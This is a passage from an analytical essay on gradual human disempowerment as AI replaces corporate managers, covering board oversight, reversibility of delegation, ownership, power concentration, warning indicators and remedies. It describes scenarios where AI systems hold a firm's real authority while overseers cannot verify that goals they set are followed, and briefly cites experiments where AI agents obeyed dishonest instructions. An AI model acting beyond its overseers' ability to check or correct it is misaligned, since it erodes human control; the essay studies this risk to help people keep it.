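The larger loss would come from directors overruling good proposals, and it would grow as AI got better at strategy. For now, AI models are unreliable at choosing between plans before the results are known, so a board loses little by deciding for itself.

Handing over a decision also doesn't disempower people if they can take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that in whole societies, delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of restoring their influence, such as effective rights to decide, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. For a firm, the ability to move back up the table may matter more than its current position in it.

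*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a firm could lose that ability. AI produces work that looks like that of skilled staff, so managers conclude that the firm no longer needs the skill. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside suppliers. The firm loses knowledge that nobody wrote down and has fewer junior posts in which people could learn it. It then copes badly when something unusual happens. A retailer that stops training assistant managers in 2027, for example, may have nobody to promote in 2032.

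Rohde's paper is theoretical, and most of its evidence comes from software development. It cites a 2025 trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools used in the trial are out of date, but it shows that skilled people can misjudge how much AI is helping them.

### Can owners, laws and customers keep firms in check?

A board can dismiss an AI system more easily than a chief executive, since software has no contract to pay off and cannot sue. But if nobody in the firm can do the work, the replacement will be another AI system, perhaps built on the same model. The board can still keep some control, as boards always have when replacing one chief executive with another, if it notices bad performance and can say what it wants instead. A board whose only information about the business comes from the AI may be unable to do either.

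*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar problem in governments. Elections and votes continue, but the important choices happen earlier, in systems that produce recommendations few people can examine. A board that votes on one recommended budget a year could be in much the same position.

Law can reserve some decisions for people, as EU law already does for many dismissals. Kulveit and colleagues object that such rules give up some of the value AI could create, and that the more value they give up, the more firms gain by evading them. Countries without the rules may also grow faster. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every rota, but a much weaker one against reserving a few large decisions a year, because the retailer's example suggests that requiring a person's approval for those gives up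 very little of that value.

Customers are another check, because a firm that ignores them loses them, whether people or AI agents run it. This check works as long as the customers are people with money. Replacing only managers would leave most households' incomes intact, so it would not weaken the check much. Replacing most workers as well would weaken it much more, because firms would then sell less to ordinary households and more to each other and to the rich. Even now, customers respond only to what they notice and care about. For decades, the tobacco industry sold people something they wanted while spending money to influence policy and public opinion.

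Another objection is that large firms have never been fully under anyone's control. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and cite earlier work that describes corporations as machines for earning a return on capital. They expect AI to make matters worse because it would pursue the same incentives more effectively. AI agents may also refuse harmful orders less often than people do, as older models did in the experiments on dishonest instructions. Still, people would be losing partial control, since they never had full control.

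Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues more broadly, because in it every feedback strengthens the trend and society slides towards disaster with little opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 and as Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike in 2023. Countries also differ, so the United States, China and the EU may follow separate paths instead of sharing one global outcome.

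The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues consider whether institutions could correct each other and explain why they doubt it. But the criticism still weakens any claim that the outcome is likely by default. Resistance may also fail, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the Luddites' revolt were often short-lived.

Managers may be less able than workers to resist in this way. American labour law, for example, does not protect supervisors who try to form a union. But firms usually rely on managers to introduce the software that might replace them, so managers can slow its introduction.

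### Would owning the firms be enough?

Even if AI did all the work and ran all the firms, people could own the firms and live on the profits. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a version of this in which everyone has equally good AI advisers, so everyone earns the same return on their investments and each person's share of total wealth stays about the same. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expects ownership to matter more, and adds that material shortage need not be the problem, because governments could pay everyone an income out of the wealth AI creates.

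Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies with the example of the landowning aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution it owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet it lost its dominance within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries. New fortunes came from factories and railways instead of farmland. Investors today could not avoid a similar loss by buying a share of everything, because they cannot buy into every new private company.

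Even if the original owners lose only 1% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real losses would be much larger, because established owners probably capture less than half of the value created in a modern economy.

This calculation shows that today's owners could lose their position, but not that AI systems would gain it. The aristocracy lost out to other people. AI systems cannot legally own property today, so the wealth would pass to people such as the founders of AI companies, unless the law changed or software came to control companies that have no human members. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations run by AI for human owners, accepts that AI could come to control much of the economy this way, but argues that people could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute income. Kulveit and colleagues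 would answer that votes count for less once a government no longer needs the voters' work or taxes.

Millidge's last reason is the most relevant to management, and it applies even if AI never owns anything. Investors already have little control over the firms they own, because managers know far more about the business and give it their full attention. Someone whose pension fund owns shares in 500 companies has no reason to study the budget of any one of them. If AI ran those companies, made decisions faster and understood markets that investors did not, the investors could receive all the profits and have almost no influence over how the companies made them.

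Ownership also depends on the state. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* imagines a government at war that seizes the factories of rich owners who contribute no work. Production would continue the next day because the same AI systems would do the same jobs.

Millidge expects most people to live better during such a transition, perhaps much better, and sees little commercial reason to build AI agents that act independently of human wishes. The reply to the ownership objection is therefore about influence, and someone who mainly wants a comfortable income could accept all of it without much worry.

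### Power for AI or for a few people

When AI replaces managers, the power they had could pass to the AI systems or to the few people who direct them. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise the first possibility and note that other writers have mostly discussed the second. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very damaging case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that inequality will become extreme under full automation unless governments tax capital heavily.

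*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. The experts ranked the concentration of power among those who own or control advanced AI as one of the five most severe. On average, they gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic harm, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance that democracy will collapse.

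One simple way to tell whether AI has increased executives' power or taken over much of their authority is to ask who can change the firm's goals and see the change take effect. For example, a chief executive might tell the agents running her contact centres to let every call last as long as the customer needs. If they do so the next morning and she can confirm it, AI has increased her power. If she can't tell whether they have complied, or never gives such an order because she relies on the AI to decide what the goals should be, the AI holds much of the real authority.

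The evidence on management is more relevant to the second possibility, in which a few people hold more power. In the companies that removed layers of management, executives chose the cuts and the goals, and they now have fewer managers who could refuse an order or warn the board. The evidence that AI itself gains power is mostly about small decisions, such as the permission requests that programmers approve without much thought. No large firm described here has let AI choose the company's direction.

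If a chief executive dismisses the managers who understood the business, she depends on the AI's account of it, and the power she gained from those managers could later pass to the AI. Power could also move to the AI's suppliers. If 500 retailers use the same company's scheduling agent, a few of that company's employees could alter shifts at all of them by changing a default setting.

### Signs that people are losing control

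Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Nobody has a tested way to measure this inside a firm. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on AI at work, found that existing measures cover workers' sense of autonomy or how much a firm delegates to technology, but not how a firm divides decision rights between people and AI.

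A firm could still begin with some simple records.

| Sign | When to worry | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget that AI proposes and people pass unchanged | It keeps rising, even for large or unusual items | People also pass good proposals unchanged |
| Time and money the board would need to reverse an AI-made decision | Nobody knows, or reversal takes longer than the harm | Some decisions are hard to reverse whoever makes them |
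| Spending that AI agents commit without approval | It grows much faster than total spending | Many small routine orders can add up to a large sum |
| Who can change the AI's goals | Only one or two executives, or only the supplier | Restricting access can also be good security |

The budget figure has the same weakness as any approval rate. Directors may change less of the budget because the AI has improved or because they have stopped checking. Trying to reverse a decision is more informative because it tests whether people could take back control. A board could undo one of the AI's price changes from last quarter in one region, and record how many days it took and whether anyone understood the consequences. The last row helps show whether power is passing to a few people or to a supplier.

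Outsiders can learn very little about this from what companies publish. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents for acknowledgements of the same 24 risks. Only four of the world's 100 largest listed companies, all in the information sector, acknowledged the risk of losing human agency, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI. None acknowledged the risk of concentrated power. Companies may deal with a risk internally without publishing anything about it, so these counts don't show how carefully they manage AI.

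### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedies are to require human oversight of critical decisions and to restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues recommend both but expect them to be stopgaps, because these measures sacrifice some of AI's benefits and many countries would need to adopt them. They write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

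Sahoo proposes that governments deliberately accept inefficiency. Institutions that work on long-term problems would have budgets that politicians could not raid in a crisis, and people would have to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI could decide faster. Decisions would be slower, and money would sit in one budget while another ran short. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without any remedy and in 25 to 35 years with milder remedies, such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the equations chosen for the model and are not forecasts. A firm could copy the idea with little effort by having its directors debate a few large decisions each year before they see the AI's recommendation.

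Taxes could share out the gains. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax based on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It argues that governments should pass one early, before they depend more on taxing AI than on taxing workers and lose their reason to care what citizens want. It overstates the comparison with oil states by wrongly describing most Saudis and Omanis as living in abject poverty, but the point about timing doesn't depend on that. A tax would make people more dependent on the government that hands out the money, the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise about redistribution. The heavy tax on capital that *Capital in the 22nd Century* favours would have to be global, presumably because owners could otherwise move their wealth elsewhere. None of these taxes would give anyone a say in how firms make decisions.

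Disclosure is an easier step. The company survey recommends that firms report on a standard list of AI risks and what they are doing about each. It notes that when Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. Decisions delegated to AI are harder to measure than emissions, and firms could file the reports without changing anything. But requiring annual reports to state which decisions AI makes without human approval, and how the board could reverse them, would at least force directors to find out.

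Firms could also keep training people who could take over from the AI. If the retailer with $1 billion in sales employed 40 trainee managers at $60,000 each, mainly for that purpose, it would spend $2.4 million a year, which is 8% of its profit and 24 times the cost of the directors' reviews. A rival that skipped the training could save this money for years before anything went wrong. Competition would therefore push firms harder to cut the training than the reviews, even though directors may need people with that training to tell them whether the AI's proposals are any good.
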